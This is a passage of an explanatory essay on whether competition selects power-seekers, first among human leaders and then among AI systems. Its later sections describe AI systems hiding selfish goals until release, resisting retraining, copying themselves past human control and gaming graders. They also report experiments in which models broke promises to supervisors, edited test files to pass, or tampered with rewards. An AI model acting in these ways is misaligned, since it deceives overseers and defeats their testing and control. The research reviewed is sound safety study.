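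Each leader then divided real money, in a game adapted from Bendahan's experiments on power. By default, the leader kept 220 points and each follower got 190. Leaders could instead give all six members 210 points each, or choose one of two selfish options, keeping 270 and giving each follower 130, or keeping 370 and giving each follower 10. A point was worth about 11 US cents. The most selfish option left the group with a total of 420 points, compared with 1,260 under the equal split.

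Berger and colleagues define hubris as the abuse of power by overconfident people. They counted leaders who overestimated their own quiz scores as overconfident, and leaders who chose either selfish option as abusing power. The table shows how many leaders did so.

| How the group got its leader | All leaders | Overconfident leaders | Other leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 15 of 48 (31%) | 11 of 28 (39%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
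| Lottery among all six | 14 of 48 (29%) | 6 of 17 (35%) | 8 of 31 (26%) |
| Lottery among the top three | 13 of 48 (27%) | 3 of 25 (12%) | 10 of 23 (43%) |

Overconfident leaders abused their power much less under the mixed rule than after a competition, as the researchers had predicted. But the other leaders abused it more, and the two effects almost cancelled out. Berger and colleagues set the second effect aside because, by their definition, only overconfident people can show hubris. Still, a follower who receives 10 points is just as badly off whether or not the leader is overconfident. About as many leaders chose the most selfish option under the mixed rule (ten) as after a competition (nine).

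The mixed rule also produced less knowledgeable leaders, who treated followers hardly any better than competition winners did. Leaders who won a competition answered 5.9 more questions correctly than the average participant, while leaders drawn from the top three answered only 3.0 more.

The researchers acknowledge that the experiment can't show whether competition picks overconfident people. More leaders were overconfident after a competition (58%) than after a full lottery (35%), but they estimated their scores after learning that they had become leaders, and students who had just won a quiz had good reason to guess high.

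Leaders' prior character seems to have mattered more than the selection rule. Before the quiz, everyone played a game in which they could return a stranger's favour or keep all the money. With other factors held constant, leaders who had kept the money had about ten times the odds of choosing a selfish split. An organization that could observe such behaviour might do better to screen for it than to hold a lottery. But candidates who knew promotion depended on returning the favour would probably return it.

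An older set of experiments is more favourable to lotteries. Haslam, McGarty and colleagues (1998), in *Inspecting the emperor's clothes*, gave small groups a survival task. Some groups had a randomly chosen leader, while others had one chosen deliberately, for example by taking the top scorer on a leadership questionnaire. The groups with random leaders performed better. In a second experiment, they also did better than groups with no appointed leader, and their members stuck more closely to the group's decision. In a third, the researchers described the set-up to other people, who did not expect this result.

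Haslam and colleagues suggest that deliberately chosen leaders may assert their superiority and so weaken the group's sense of being a team. That would fit Nevicka's finding that groups with narcissistic leaders shared less information. However, leading a survival exercise requires little unusual skill, and nobody gains lasting power from it. The management website Corporate Rebels reports that the researchers expect random selection to help most when a group has a clear shared goal and is inclined to work democratically.

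### Who wants a government job in India and Denmark

Lotteries change how leaders are chosen from among the candidates, but an institution may already have attracted the wrong candidates. Hanna and Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, tested for this problem in India, where many officials take bribes or collect pay for days they don't work.

Researchers asked 669 final-year students in Bangalore to roll a die 42 times in private and report each result. Higher numbers paid more, so students could gain by lying, and nobody could prove that any one student had lied. Honest students' totals would average about 147. The median student reported 164, which only about one honest student in 20 would reach. Students whose totals were one standard deviation higher were 4.2 percentage points more likely to prefer a government job. Students who gave less to charity in another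 task were also more likely to prefer one.

Hanna and Wang then checked whether the dice task predicts misconduct at work. They gave it to 165 government nurses, with sweets instead of money as the prize. Inspectors had made surprise visits to the nurses' clinics over about two years. Nurses who reported above-median totals were about 7 percentage points more likely to be absent when they should have been working. The nurses' totals were not linked to the attendance of doctors at the same clinics, which makes it less likely that badly run clinics explain the result.

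India chooses many of its officials through competitive written exams. In this sample, ability had no clear link with cheating, and the link between cheating and wanting a government job was no stronger among able students. A harder exam would therefore select cleverer officials who were just as dishonest on average.

Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, found the opposite pattern in Denmark, which regularly ranks among the least corrupt countries. They studied 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen, whose graduates fill many senior government posts. The students thought of a number from 1 to 6, watched a die roll on a screen and then reported their number. They did this 40 times and earned more for each match.

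If a student cheats in a share *c* of the rounds and answers honestly in the rest, the expected share of matches is *c* + (1 − *c*)/6. Solving for *c* gives the student's estimated cheat rate:

*c* = 6/5 × (share of matches − 1/6)

A student who reported 20 matches out of 40 would have an estimated cheat rate of 40%. The average was 42%, so Danish students were not especially honest. But those who ranked public administration among their top two career choices cheated 36% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The would-be administrators were about 0.15 standard deviations more honest than the whole sample. In the earlier example, one promotion round raised appetite for power, a different trait, by nearly the same amount (0.20 standard deviations).

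### What might explain the difference

Corruption may sustain itself, because government jobs attract people who want bribes when officials can take them safely, and these people then keep the system corrupt. They have less reason to apply where bribery is rare. *Behavioral Dishonesty in the Public Sector* (Olsen, Hjorth and colleagues, 2019) found that dishonesty among prospective public employees was higher in more corrupt countries. This is consistent with corruption sustaining itself, but it doesn't show that prospective public employees are more dishonest than classmates who want other careers.

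Another possible explanation is pay. Private employers paid graduates like those in the Danish study about 5,000 kroner ($833) a month more than the government did at the start of their careers. In Barfort and colleagues' data, students who cared more about pay cheated more and were less interested in public administration, while those who gave more to charity cheated less and were more interested. Holding these two measures constant reduced the difference in cheating between students with more and less interest in public administration by 30%.

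The researchers also asked students to choose between their preferred public job and their preferred private job at various hypothetical salaries. At roughly the actual pay gap, those who chose the public job cheated at a rate 9 percentage points lower than those who chose the private one. The difference shrank as public pay rose, and when the public job paid at least 10,000 kroner more, the students who chose it cheated more than the others. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that the honesty of a candidate pool depends partly on pay. In many developing countries, government jobs pay better than private ones, so they may attract people who care most about money, even without counting bribes.

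Corruption alone can't explain the contrast between India and Denmark. In 2018 the watchdog Transparency International ranked Russia as more corrupt than India (138th of 180 countries, against 78th), yet a Russian study's results mostly resembled Denmark's. In *Self-Selection into Public Service When Corruption is Widespread*, Gans-Morse, Kalgin and colleagues (2021) tested about 1,200 students at a leading Moscow university and a regional one. At the Moscow university, students who wanted public jobs cheated less, bribed less and gave more to charity than those who wanted private-sector jobs. At the regional university, would-be civil servants were less likely to bribe but more likely to cheat.

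Pay is a better explanation for the Russian case, since the Russian government generally pays less than private employers. The federal civil service pays more than other parts of government, and students who wanted to join it were in some ways more like those heading for the private sector. Gans-Morse and colleagues also suggest that Russian corruption may come more from how officials change after they join than from who joins. If so, recruiting honest people would not be enough to prevent corruption.

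Ukraine fits this pattern less well. *Self-Selection into Corrupt Judiciaries* (Gans-Morse, 2022) found that students at an elite law academy who wanted to become judges, prosecutors or investigators were less altruistic and more willing to cheat or bribe than those who wanted to become defence attorneys or commercial lawyers. Perhaps the post matters more than the country, because a prosecutor can demand much larger bribes than a schoolteacher. With only four countries, which differ in many other ways, nobody can separate these explanations.

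Danish politics also suggests that the type of post affects who seeks it. In van de Wardt's survey, Danes who were less honest and humble were more likely to have run for office, although public administration attracts the more honest students. Cheating at dice is relevant to the condition about norms in the test for a maximizer, but it is not the same as wanting power, and it is little evidence of whether someone would ever have enough power.

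### Groups that punish dominators

Some small societies go further and punish people who act like a boss. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm surveyed reports on 48 small-scale societies, including many foraging bands. He argued that people in these societies want to dominate others as much as people elsewhere do, but want even more to avoid being dominated. The weaker members therefore unite to control anyone who tries to rule them, an arrangement Boehm called a reverse dominance hierarchy.

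People usually start by criticizing or ridiculing someone who boasts, and ignoring someone who gives orders. If that fails, they may move away from the offender or expel him, and in extreme cases they kill him. The anthropologist Richard Lee found that the !Kung of the Kalahari insulted the meat a successful hunter brought home, however good it was. One man told Lee that a young hunter who kills a lot of game comes to think of himself as a chief, and that the insults cool his heart.

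In such a group, an obvious desire for power could reduce a person's chance of leading, which would make the correlation in the selection formula negative. Good hunters and wise elders can still gain influence through prestige, but they lose it if they start giving orders. If Boehm is right, a population can have no ruler even when many of its members want to rule.

The main criticism of Boehm concerns his evidence, which came from scattered accounts by ethnographers. Most of them were not systematically recording attempts to dominate. A dramatic expulsion is more likely to appear in such accounts than a bully whom everyone tolerated, so we can't tell how often the sanctions worked. Earlier foragers may also have lived differently from the recent peoples in these accounts, many of whom lived on poor land under the influence of states and traders. On the Northwest Coast of North America, foragers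 with rich salmon runs had hereditary nobles and slaves.

That example also supports a rival explanation, that people stay equal mainly because they move often and can't store wealth. A would-be ruler then has nothing to hoard, and followers can leave. Mobility and sanctions may both matter, since people can defy a bully more easily if they are able to leave.

Large organizations lack some of these conditions. Members of a band watch one another every day, while most employees of a large company never meet its chief executive. Ridicule works best against openly domineering people. Someone who builds alliances quietly and acts modest, as Sadat did before he became president, might never provoke it.

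### Asking subordinates before promoting someone

Companies can copy part of this arrangement by letting subordinates judge candidates for promotion. Subordinates have usually known a manager long enough for a good first impression to fade. In Grijalva's meta-analysis, narcissists' advantage in emerging as leaders was about half as large among people who had known each other for at least a week. If promotions followed the same pattern, the shift in narcissism over eight rounds would fall from about 1.7 standard deviations to 0.9, though the evidence for that difference is thin.

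Subordinates also see how a manager treats people who can't help the manager's career. The boss's opinion is poor evidence of this, because an ambitious person has good reason to charm the boss. Some of the companies in Babiak's study had useful information of this kind about their most psychopathic managers but gave it too little weight.

Subordinates may be no harder to impress than supervisors, however. In Grijalva's meta-analysis, subordinates' ratings of how well someone leads favoured narcissists slightly more than supervisors' ratings did, so a company might gain nothing by asking subordinates who leads well. It might do better to ask them about specific acts, such as whether the manager insults people or takes credit for their work. Narcissistic leaders tend to do such things more often, and subordinates can report them without judging the manager's overall ability.

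In *Improving Management through Worker Evaluations* (2022), Jing Cai and Shing-Yi Wang report a field experiment with such ratings at a Chinese car manufacturer. Workers in randomly chosen teams evaluated their managers every month. Fewer workers left these teams, and the teams became more productive. The improvement seems to have come from managers treating their workers better, so the experiment doesn't show that feedback changes who gets promoted.

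There seems to be no trial of whether giving subordinates a say in promotions weakens the advantage of power-seekers. Researchers would have to measure managers' personalities, randomly assign some divisions to give subordinates a say, and compare the people who rose there with those who rose in other divisions over several years. They would also have to follow those people afterwards, because a calculating manager could treat subordinates well until there was no higher post to win. Anonymous ratings would protect subordinates from revenge but wouldn't solve that problem.

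### No single strength of selection

Whether selection favours power-seekers depends on the rules and the pool of candidates. The correlation of 0.16 comes mostly from brief meetings between strangers. It could be much higher in a police state that needs ruthless officials, and negative in a band that drives out bullies. Applicants can also be more or less power-seeking than the wider population before any contest begins. The second step of the four-step reply, that competition favours those with more appetite for power, therefore needs separate evidence for each kind of contest, including any in which developers choose which traits to keep in AI systems.

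## Whether AI systems would pass through a comparable selection

The last step of the four-step reply is the claim that AI systems vary too, and that developers, users and markets select among them much as boards and voters select leaders. AI systems face selection in at least four places, and some of these resemble a human contest much more than others.

| Where selection happens | What varies | Who or what chooses | What the choice rewards |
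|---|---|---|---|
| Training updates | Small changes to the model's internal settings | An algorithm, using scores that developers design | Better predictions, answers or task results |
| Release | Versions trained with different data or methods | The developer | Ability, low cost, good results on safety tests |
| Purchase | Competing products | Users, companies and governments | Usefulness, price, reliability, sometimes flattery |
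| Authority at work | Agents with different models, instructions and records | Managers, or other AI systems that supervise | Finished work and few visible mistakes |

The last row describes the process closest to a promotion. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with little supervision. A company that runs many agents might give those with good records larger budgets, and later control over other agents. Managers would often see an agent's results but not how it got them, so an agent that hid its mistakes could look like the best candidate.

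Training is the least like a promotion. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. In each update, an algorithm calculates which small changes to the weights would have improved the model's score on recent examples, and makes them. Training is a mixture of selection and upbringing because it repeatedly changes one system instead of choosing among several. A company can only promote people as power-hungry as those it already employs, but training can produce a trait that no earlier version of the model had.

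The choice of which version to release probably adds less. If a developer picks the best of ten finished candidates, the selection intensity is about 1.54. With a correlation of 0.16, as in the human examples, power-seeking would rise by about 0.25 standard deviations. The correlation could be quite different for AI systems, and it would be negative if developers rejected candidates that sought power. Customers may have a more lasting influence, because developers put money into what sells and competitors copy it.

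### Natural selection among AI systems

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will act on AI systems and favour selfish ones. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, dispute that conclusion but accept its starting point, which is three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin:

- Variation: individuals differ from one another.
- Heredity: later individuals resemble the ones they came from.
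- Differential fitness: some kinds leave more successors than others.

AI systems meet all three conditions for selection, at least minimally. Developers build many different systems, base new versions on old ones and copy what succeeds. Hendrycks expects companies and governments to hand over more decisions to AI to keep up with their rivals. He expects them to adopt the most effective agents, and he expects those agents to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints.

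Suppose one firm instructs its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent to break it whenever the likely fine is smaller than the profit. The rival's agent can do everything the first one can, plus some profitable illegal things. If the authorities rarely catch it, other firms will copy it, and lawbreaking agents will spread without anyone having intended that.

The Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait changes between generations, helps show what this argument depends on:

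change in the average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*W* + E(*w* × Δ*z*)/*W*

Here *z* is a system's score on the trait, *w* is the number of successors it leaves, and *W* is the average of *w*. Δ*z* is the average score of a system's successors minus its own score. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if high scorers tend to leave more successors, and E is the average over all systems. The first term is selection. The second covers all changes in the trait between a system and its successors, including those caused by retraining.

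In an invented example, two of four systems score 0 for power-seeking and leave one successor each, while the other two score 1 and leave two each. If the successors are exact copies, the average score rises from 0.50 to 0.67. But if developers retrain the successors of the power-seeking systems until they score 0.7, the average falls to 0.47, even though those systems still leave twice as many successors. Hendrycks's argument is mainly about the first term, differences in how many successors systems leave. How much that term matters depends on how well developers control the second, changes between systems and their successors.

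Heredity also limits how far selection can build up. Companies compete and sometimes spin off new companies, but *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* argues that this isn't enough for evolution. Much of a company's character comes from its leaders, who can't be duplicated when it spins off a new one. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection can't accumulate over more than about four generations.

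An AI model trained from scratch can still inherit traits from earlier models, because developers reuse much of the data, code and tests, and often train on text that an older model wrote. Useful abilities clearly carry over, but it is harder to say whether a tendency to seek power would.

### Why competition may disfavour lazy systems

A selfish system could still be satisfied at some point, so the reply also needs a reason why competition would favour systems that never are. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares offer one in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They grant that someone who only relaxes in the sun won't become a tyrant, but they don't expect companies to build lazy AI systems, because these would make less money. They add in *Can we just make it lazy?* that users want a system that works hard on their requests,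 and that companies want one that works hard at keeping users.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training for laziness would work even if a company tried it. They predict that penalizing a model for doing too much on practice problems would produce only a "surface patch". In their view, pushing towards a goal takes simpler machinery than pushing a little, stopping, and never building anything that pushes harder. They base this view on a general lesson from past research rather than a particular experiment.

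They also argue that satisficing is unstable. A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough and looks no further. Someone who hates work might build a servant who isn't lazy to do all of it. A satisficing AI could likewise build a system that keeps looking for better options, or change itself into one, if that were an easy way to finish the job.

This shows that a satisficer might create a maximizer, but not that it usually would. An agent that wants one task finished can often build an ordinary tool that does the task and stops, which is easier than building a mind with unlimited ambitions. The risk is greater for an agent with many tasks. If it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of building such a mind on each task, it would have about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 tasks.

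The claim about profit also fails to distinguish persistence from maximization. Customers pay for persistence, but a system that works on a software fault for ten hours and then stops is not a maximizer. Customers have some reason to avoid maximizers, since someone who needs a delivery schedule by noon can't use a perfect one that arrives next month. Companies don't usually ask their chief executives to maximize one thing either.

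Yudkowsky and Soares make a better point, that laziness can hide a desire for large changes. They ask people who say they have no vast ambitions whether they could be persuaded to wipe out malaria if they found a friendly genie that reliably granted wishes. In the toy model from the start, the genie lowers such a person's burden *c* without changing their appetite *a*, so they stop at a much higher level of power. For a very capable AI system, *c* could be tiny.

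Goals might also grow in scale. Most training tasks are small and short, so they don't directly reward a model for caring about the whole world or the next century. Life in small foraging bands didn't reward that either, yet some people now spend decades trying to change the world's politics or science. A model rewarded for collecting resources in a small simulated world might learn to collect as much as it can, or only enough for the task. If the simulated world never holds more than enough, both goals produce the same behaviour, so developers can't tell which one the model has learned.

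Developers have a commercial reason to want AI systems whose goals extend to larger tasks and longer timescales, because a system that runs a company has to weigh consequences years ahead. But limits learned on small tasks can also carry over to larger ones. A model that learned to request approval before spending $100 might also do so before spending $100 million. A model whose main goal was to stay under human direction would have little reason to seek power over people, however large its tasks became.

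### Breeding or blind selection

Boudry and Friederich's main objection to Hendrycks is that natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures only when it is blind. Lewontin's conditions also hold for dogs, which vary, inherit their temperament and leave different numbers of puppies. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. Humans decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw, so Boudry and Friederich regard these systems as domesticated. They expect developers to try to weed out any that show signs of deceiving people or seeking dominance.

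They point out that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe. People bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if the systems "went feral", meaning that they copied themselves without human control and competed for computing time and money.

Boudry and Friederich cite aviation and nuclear power as evidence against the idea that market competition will erode safety. Airlines compete hard, but flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety, crashes ruin reputations and regulators set standards. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics predicted that competition would weaken its standards. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, since it can go wrong in many more ways and even its developers understand it poorly. Another difference is that airline passengers demand safety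 because they themselves die in crashes, whereas an AI agent that cheats or bullies may harm everyone except the customer who pays for it.

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises on its own. But they worry that even breeding could erode human control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, farmers selected animals for traits that didn't affect human control over them. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could make them better at deceiving people and escaping control.

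Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have become far better than grandmasters without becoming any harder to control. This supports the claim that ability alone doesn't produce a desire to dominate. But it is weak evidence about control, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent that writes software and manages accounts has many more ways to cause trouble.

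The two sides also disagree about what happens when there are many breeders. Anyone can copy and modify a model if its developer has published the weights, and online platforms may then favour versions that hold people's attention or evade filters. Boudry answers that people with bad intentions are still breeders, and that a variety of breeders makes it less likely that all AI systems will develop the same trait, just as dogs developed in many directions. But if instrumental convergence is right, money, access and influence help with almost any goal. Selectors with quite different aims could then all favour systems that acquire these things, whereas dog breeders with different aims had no such reason to produce the same kind of dog.

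Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Even if a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 failures in a million real tasks. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that breeders chose dogs by their outward traits for millennia and knew nothing about genes. But breeders also got results they hadn't intended, such as flat-faced bulldogs that struggle to breathe. That problem is easy to notice, whereas a side effect in an AI system might appear only in situations that nobody tested.

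A system that already had selfish goals and understood how developers were testing it might also deliberately hide those goals by behaving well until after its release. Boudry and Friederich agree, but object that this assumes the selfishness that natural selection was supposed to explain. Their objection is a fair answer to Hendrycks, but it is weaker against the four-step reply, which requires only that some power-seeking systems exist and that selection favours them, however they arose.

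Boudry also denies that today's language models deceive people in any self-interested sense. They imitate human text, which contains plenty of deception, and once a model is in use, its future doesn't depend on whether a particular lie succeeds. During training, however, a false answer that fools the grader raises the score, and the next update makes similar answers more likely. This could lead to reward-seeking, in which a system tries to score well with whatever grades it instead of doing what its users or developers want. A system can learn this without any wish to survive or leave copies of itself.

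The Darwin Gödel Machine shows how hard it can be to distinguish breeding from blind selection. It picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests whether the new agent codes better. Müller and colleagues think such methods are moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that humans chose the coding tests, and so still decide what counts as success. But the tests check only whether the code works, so they could favour an unwanted habit that helps agents pass. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeding and blind selection until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

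Tests have begun to show how fully feral systems could arise. Müller and colleagues cite some in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they exploited security weaknesses to do so. They acknowledge that self-copying is not yet the result of evolution, but it could let systems escape the human control that breeding requires. Any imperfect attempt to eliminate such systems would then favour those best at evading it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than a catastrophe.

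### Whether developers would weed out maximizers

If developers do select AI systems for good behaviour, maximizers should be among the first eliminated. A system that is still too weak to overpower people gains nothing by grabbing power openly, because its developers will shut it down and change how they train the next one. Total devotion to one goal is a handicap unless the system wins outright, because it puts effort into plotting that a rival system can put into its work.

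Routine upgrades add to the pressure. Suppose a company plans to retrain an AI system that runs one factory so that it can run a different one. A system with several modest goals would lose little, but one that cares only about the first factory's output would lose everything it cares about, so it has a reason to resist at once, even if it will probably fail. Human power-seekers don't have this problem. Stalin could look dull for years because nobody was going to change his ambitions in the meantime.

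This argument assumes that AI systems gain ability gradually, that taking over the world is difficult, and that the people in charge punish bad behaviour. But an army might reward ruthlessness, and a company might ignore misconduct while its profits rise. Developers can also only punish behaviour they notice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each round of testing removes 90% of the systems that seek power openly but only 5% of those that conceal it. After five rounds, 1 in 100,000 of the open power-seekers would remain, compared with 77% of the concealed ones.

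Testing of this kind could therefore remove nearly all the reckless maximizers and leave most of the patient ones. But the patient ones would also have to keep their goals through every round of retraining, including changes developers made for unrelated reasons. How often that would happen depends on how training works, which we can't learn by studying the careers of human politicians.

### How AI selection differs from a human career

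People choose whether to compete for leadership positions, and ambitious people are more likely to do so. Developers and customers generally decide where AI systems are used, so ambition doesn't make a system more likely to be a candidate in this way. An agent might ask for more access than its task requires, but a company can refuse and treat the request as a warning.

Many AI systems also have nothing like a career. Boudry cites Eric Drexler's observation that a single product may combine dozens of models, each of which runs only for a brief task. A system that exists for a few minutes has little opportunity to build up power for itself. But developers are building agents that work for longer and keep records, so this difference may shrink.

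Selection also needs variation, and copies of one model vary little. The shift in the selection formula is in standard deviations, so if copies vary in their tendency to seek power only a tenth as much as separately trained models do, the same contest will shift the trait only a tenth as far. Copies still differ in their instructions, tools and past experience, but a manager who promotes the best of 1,000 copies will mostly be rewarding luck and circumstances. This weakens the reply, because a moderate model would have few extreme copies to select.

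Training could select for power-seeking more strongly than human contests for leadership do. Making a single human contest harder to win mostly selects for luckier winners. Training scores a model on an enormous number of tasks, so luck averages out, and each update builds on the last, so a behaviour that improves results only slightly can become a strong habit. If gaining extra access or control regularly raised the score, training could produce a much stronger tendency to seek power than any human contest could select for. If graders penalized power-seeking, training could suppress it just as strongly, or suppress only its visible forms.

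Developers can also learn things about a model that no voter can learn about a politician. They can put the same model in thousands of invented situations, offer it power it doesn't need, and see whether it accepts. If they don't like the results, they can retrain the model or withdraw it. This should make selecting AI systems safer than selecting human leaders, provided that the model behaves the same way when a situation doesn't look like a test, and that the developer is willing to delay a profitable release.

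Finally, copies of one model may hold many posts. In the earlier contest that 1 person in 1,000 won, 7% of the winners were very power-hungry. If a country filled 1,000 posts through such contests, about 70 would go to very power-hungry people, and the other 930 leaders could oppose them. If copies of a single model filled all 1,000 posts, and that model had a 7% chance of being very power-hungry, the expected number would still be 70. But there would be a 93% chance that none of the copies was very power-hungry and a 7% chance that all of them were.

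Human power-seekers also obstruct one another, as narcissistic executives seem to do. Copies of a power-seeking model might compete too if each sought power for itself, but if they shared a goal, they could cooperate more easily than human rivals. Developers who tested the model well would make all 1,000 posts safer, but any fault they missed would be present in every post.

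## Experiments on what training and competition favour in AI systems

In reinforcement learning (RL), a grader scores a model's attempts at tasks. This can make the model reward-seeking, meaning that it aims for whatever the grader scores highly. A model can seek reward without seeking power, just as a student who cares only about marks may cheat in an exam without wanting to run the school.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, researchers have to create situations where the grader rewards something the developers don't want.

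### Giving o3 a grader that disagrees with its developers

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research created such disagreements by changing what a model believed about its grader. They used four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of one RL run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each on thousands of invented memos, news articles and style guides. In one set of documents, OpenAI's grader preferred single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. Another set swapped the preferences.

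The documents described only what each party preferred, never how AI models behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model might not believe that a company's leadership cares about quotation marks, or might guess that someone was testing it.

The difference between the two copies measures whose side the model takes:

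gap = (share of programs in the grader's preferred style) − (share in that same style when the preferences are swapped)

The gap is positive if the model sides with the grader, negative if it sides with the leadership, and about zero if it ignores both.

Højmark and colleagues repeated this with two other features of coding style and added users and a fictional EU law as parties, which required 36 copies of each version. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew during training. Gaps between the other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to anything in the documents. But of the four sets of tasks that the researchers discuss individually, only two showed a clear increase, while the other two gave mixed results.

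Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested the model's honesty when it conflicted with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and completing the assignment. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty | Gap |
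|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the late version had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise less often than the early version did. The same pattern appeared in a task where the model could falsify figures in a report to regulators.

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before seeing any documents, so the documents about finishing tasks did not make it dishonest. Learning that the grader wanted honesty changed its behaviour. A developer would have no reason to expect honesty once the model concluded that nobody was grading it, though one who saw only the 9% rate might think the model valued keeping its word.

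Breaking a promise for a reward is relevant to the condition about norms in the test for a maximizer. The experiment doesn't test the other two conditions, because nobody offered the model more money, access or authority than its task required, and using the quotation marks its grader prefers gives a model no control over anyone.

### How far the o3 result extends

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the party each version was trained to please, except that the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

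Another check used two models that Redwood Research, a separate AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks with automatic tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. On short programming tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood had already noticed that gpt-oss-120b seemed to learn reward-seeking faster.

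The trend over training comes from a single run of one model family, and most of the tasks were short. Training on the documents could also have changed the copies in ways the researchers didn't look for.

Other companies' models show signs of similar behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. In some of these, neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in another model, Claude Fable 5, its training score fell. Thinking about the grader had apparently been raising the score, so training would strengthen the habit.

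### Why varied training favours strategies that work everywhere

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which parts of training make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several kinds of RL training. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as seeking reward.

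The selection term of the Price equation gives a simple version of how a trait spreads. Suppose a trait appears in a share *p* of a model's attempts, and attempts with the trait score *D* higher on average than attempts without it. One training step then changes the share by about

Δ*p* = *η* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × *D*

where *η* is the size of the step. A trait that appears in 1% of attempts spreads about 25 times more slowly than an equally useful one that appears in half of them. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates similar "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the habits a model has before RL begins have a large effect on what it learns.

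Training on varied tasks can overcome such a head start. Suppose a model can succeed at a task in two ways. It can use a trick that works only on that kind of task, or it can work out what the grader rewards, which works on every kind. In this example, with invented numbers, the model at first uses the trick 100 times as often. Each training step multiplies the weight of any successful approach by 1.01, and the developer can run at most 1,000 steps.

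If all the tasks are of one kind, the trick and reasoning about the grader gain equally, so the trick stays 100 times as common. If there are ten kinds of task, each trick gets only 100 steps of reinforcement, while reasoning about the grader gets all 1,000 and ends up about 77 times as common as the trick on each kind of task.

This depends on how well learning carries over between tasks. If only a tenth of each step on one kind of task carried over to the others, each trick would still be about 41 times as common as reasoning about the grader. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, likewise found that reward-seeking can win even when it starts out very unlikely, if training is diverse enough. A reader's comment on that essay adds that learning must also transfer between tasks.

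The eight promotion rounds described earlier work similarly. A friendly boss helps someone in one round, just as a local trick helps a model on one kind of task, but the advantage of a trait that helps in every round accumulates. Training differs in that it also changes the model itself.

Reward-seeking works on nearly every task, but doing the task as the developers intended also works wherever the grader is accurate. If graders wrongly rewarded cheating in 5% of the tasks in the example, reward-seeking would gain on honest work in only about 50 of the 1,000 steps, and its weight relative to honest work would rise by about 64%. So grader accuracy matters as much as the variety of the tasks.

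*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested what language models learn when trained in four games with loopholes in the grading. In one game, the model could tamper with its own reward, and in another, it evaluated its own work. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

### Motives that earn the same score

Developers can know which behaviour training rewards without knowing why a model behaves that way. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes a model as a collection of cognitive patterns. It defines a cognitive pattern as a "computation within the AI that influences the AI's actions" (quoted in Betley, 2026, *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*). A pattern gains influence if the actions it leads to score well, whatever the reason for those actions.

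Quite different motives can pass this filter. The table gives three that Mallen and Shlegeris consider, with a well-intentioned model for comparison.

| What drives the model | Why it scores well in training | What might happen when nobody is grading |
|---|---|---|
| Doing what its developers intend | It does the task properly | It carries on as before |
| Reward | It works out what the grader wants | Its behaviour is hard to predict |
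| A patchwork of habits | Each habit worked on some kind of task | Some habits misfire on unfamiliar tasks |
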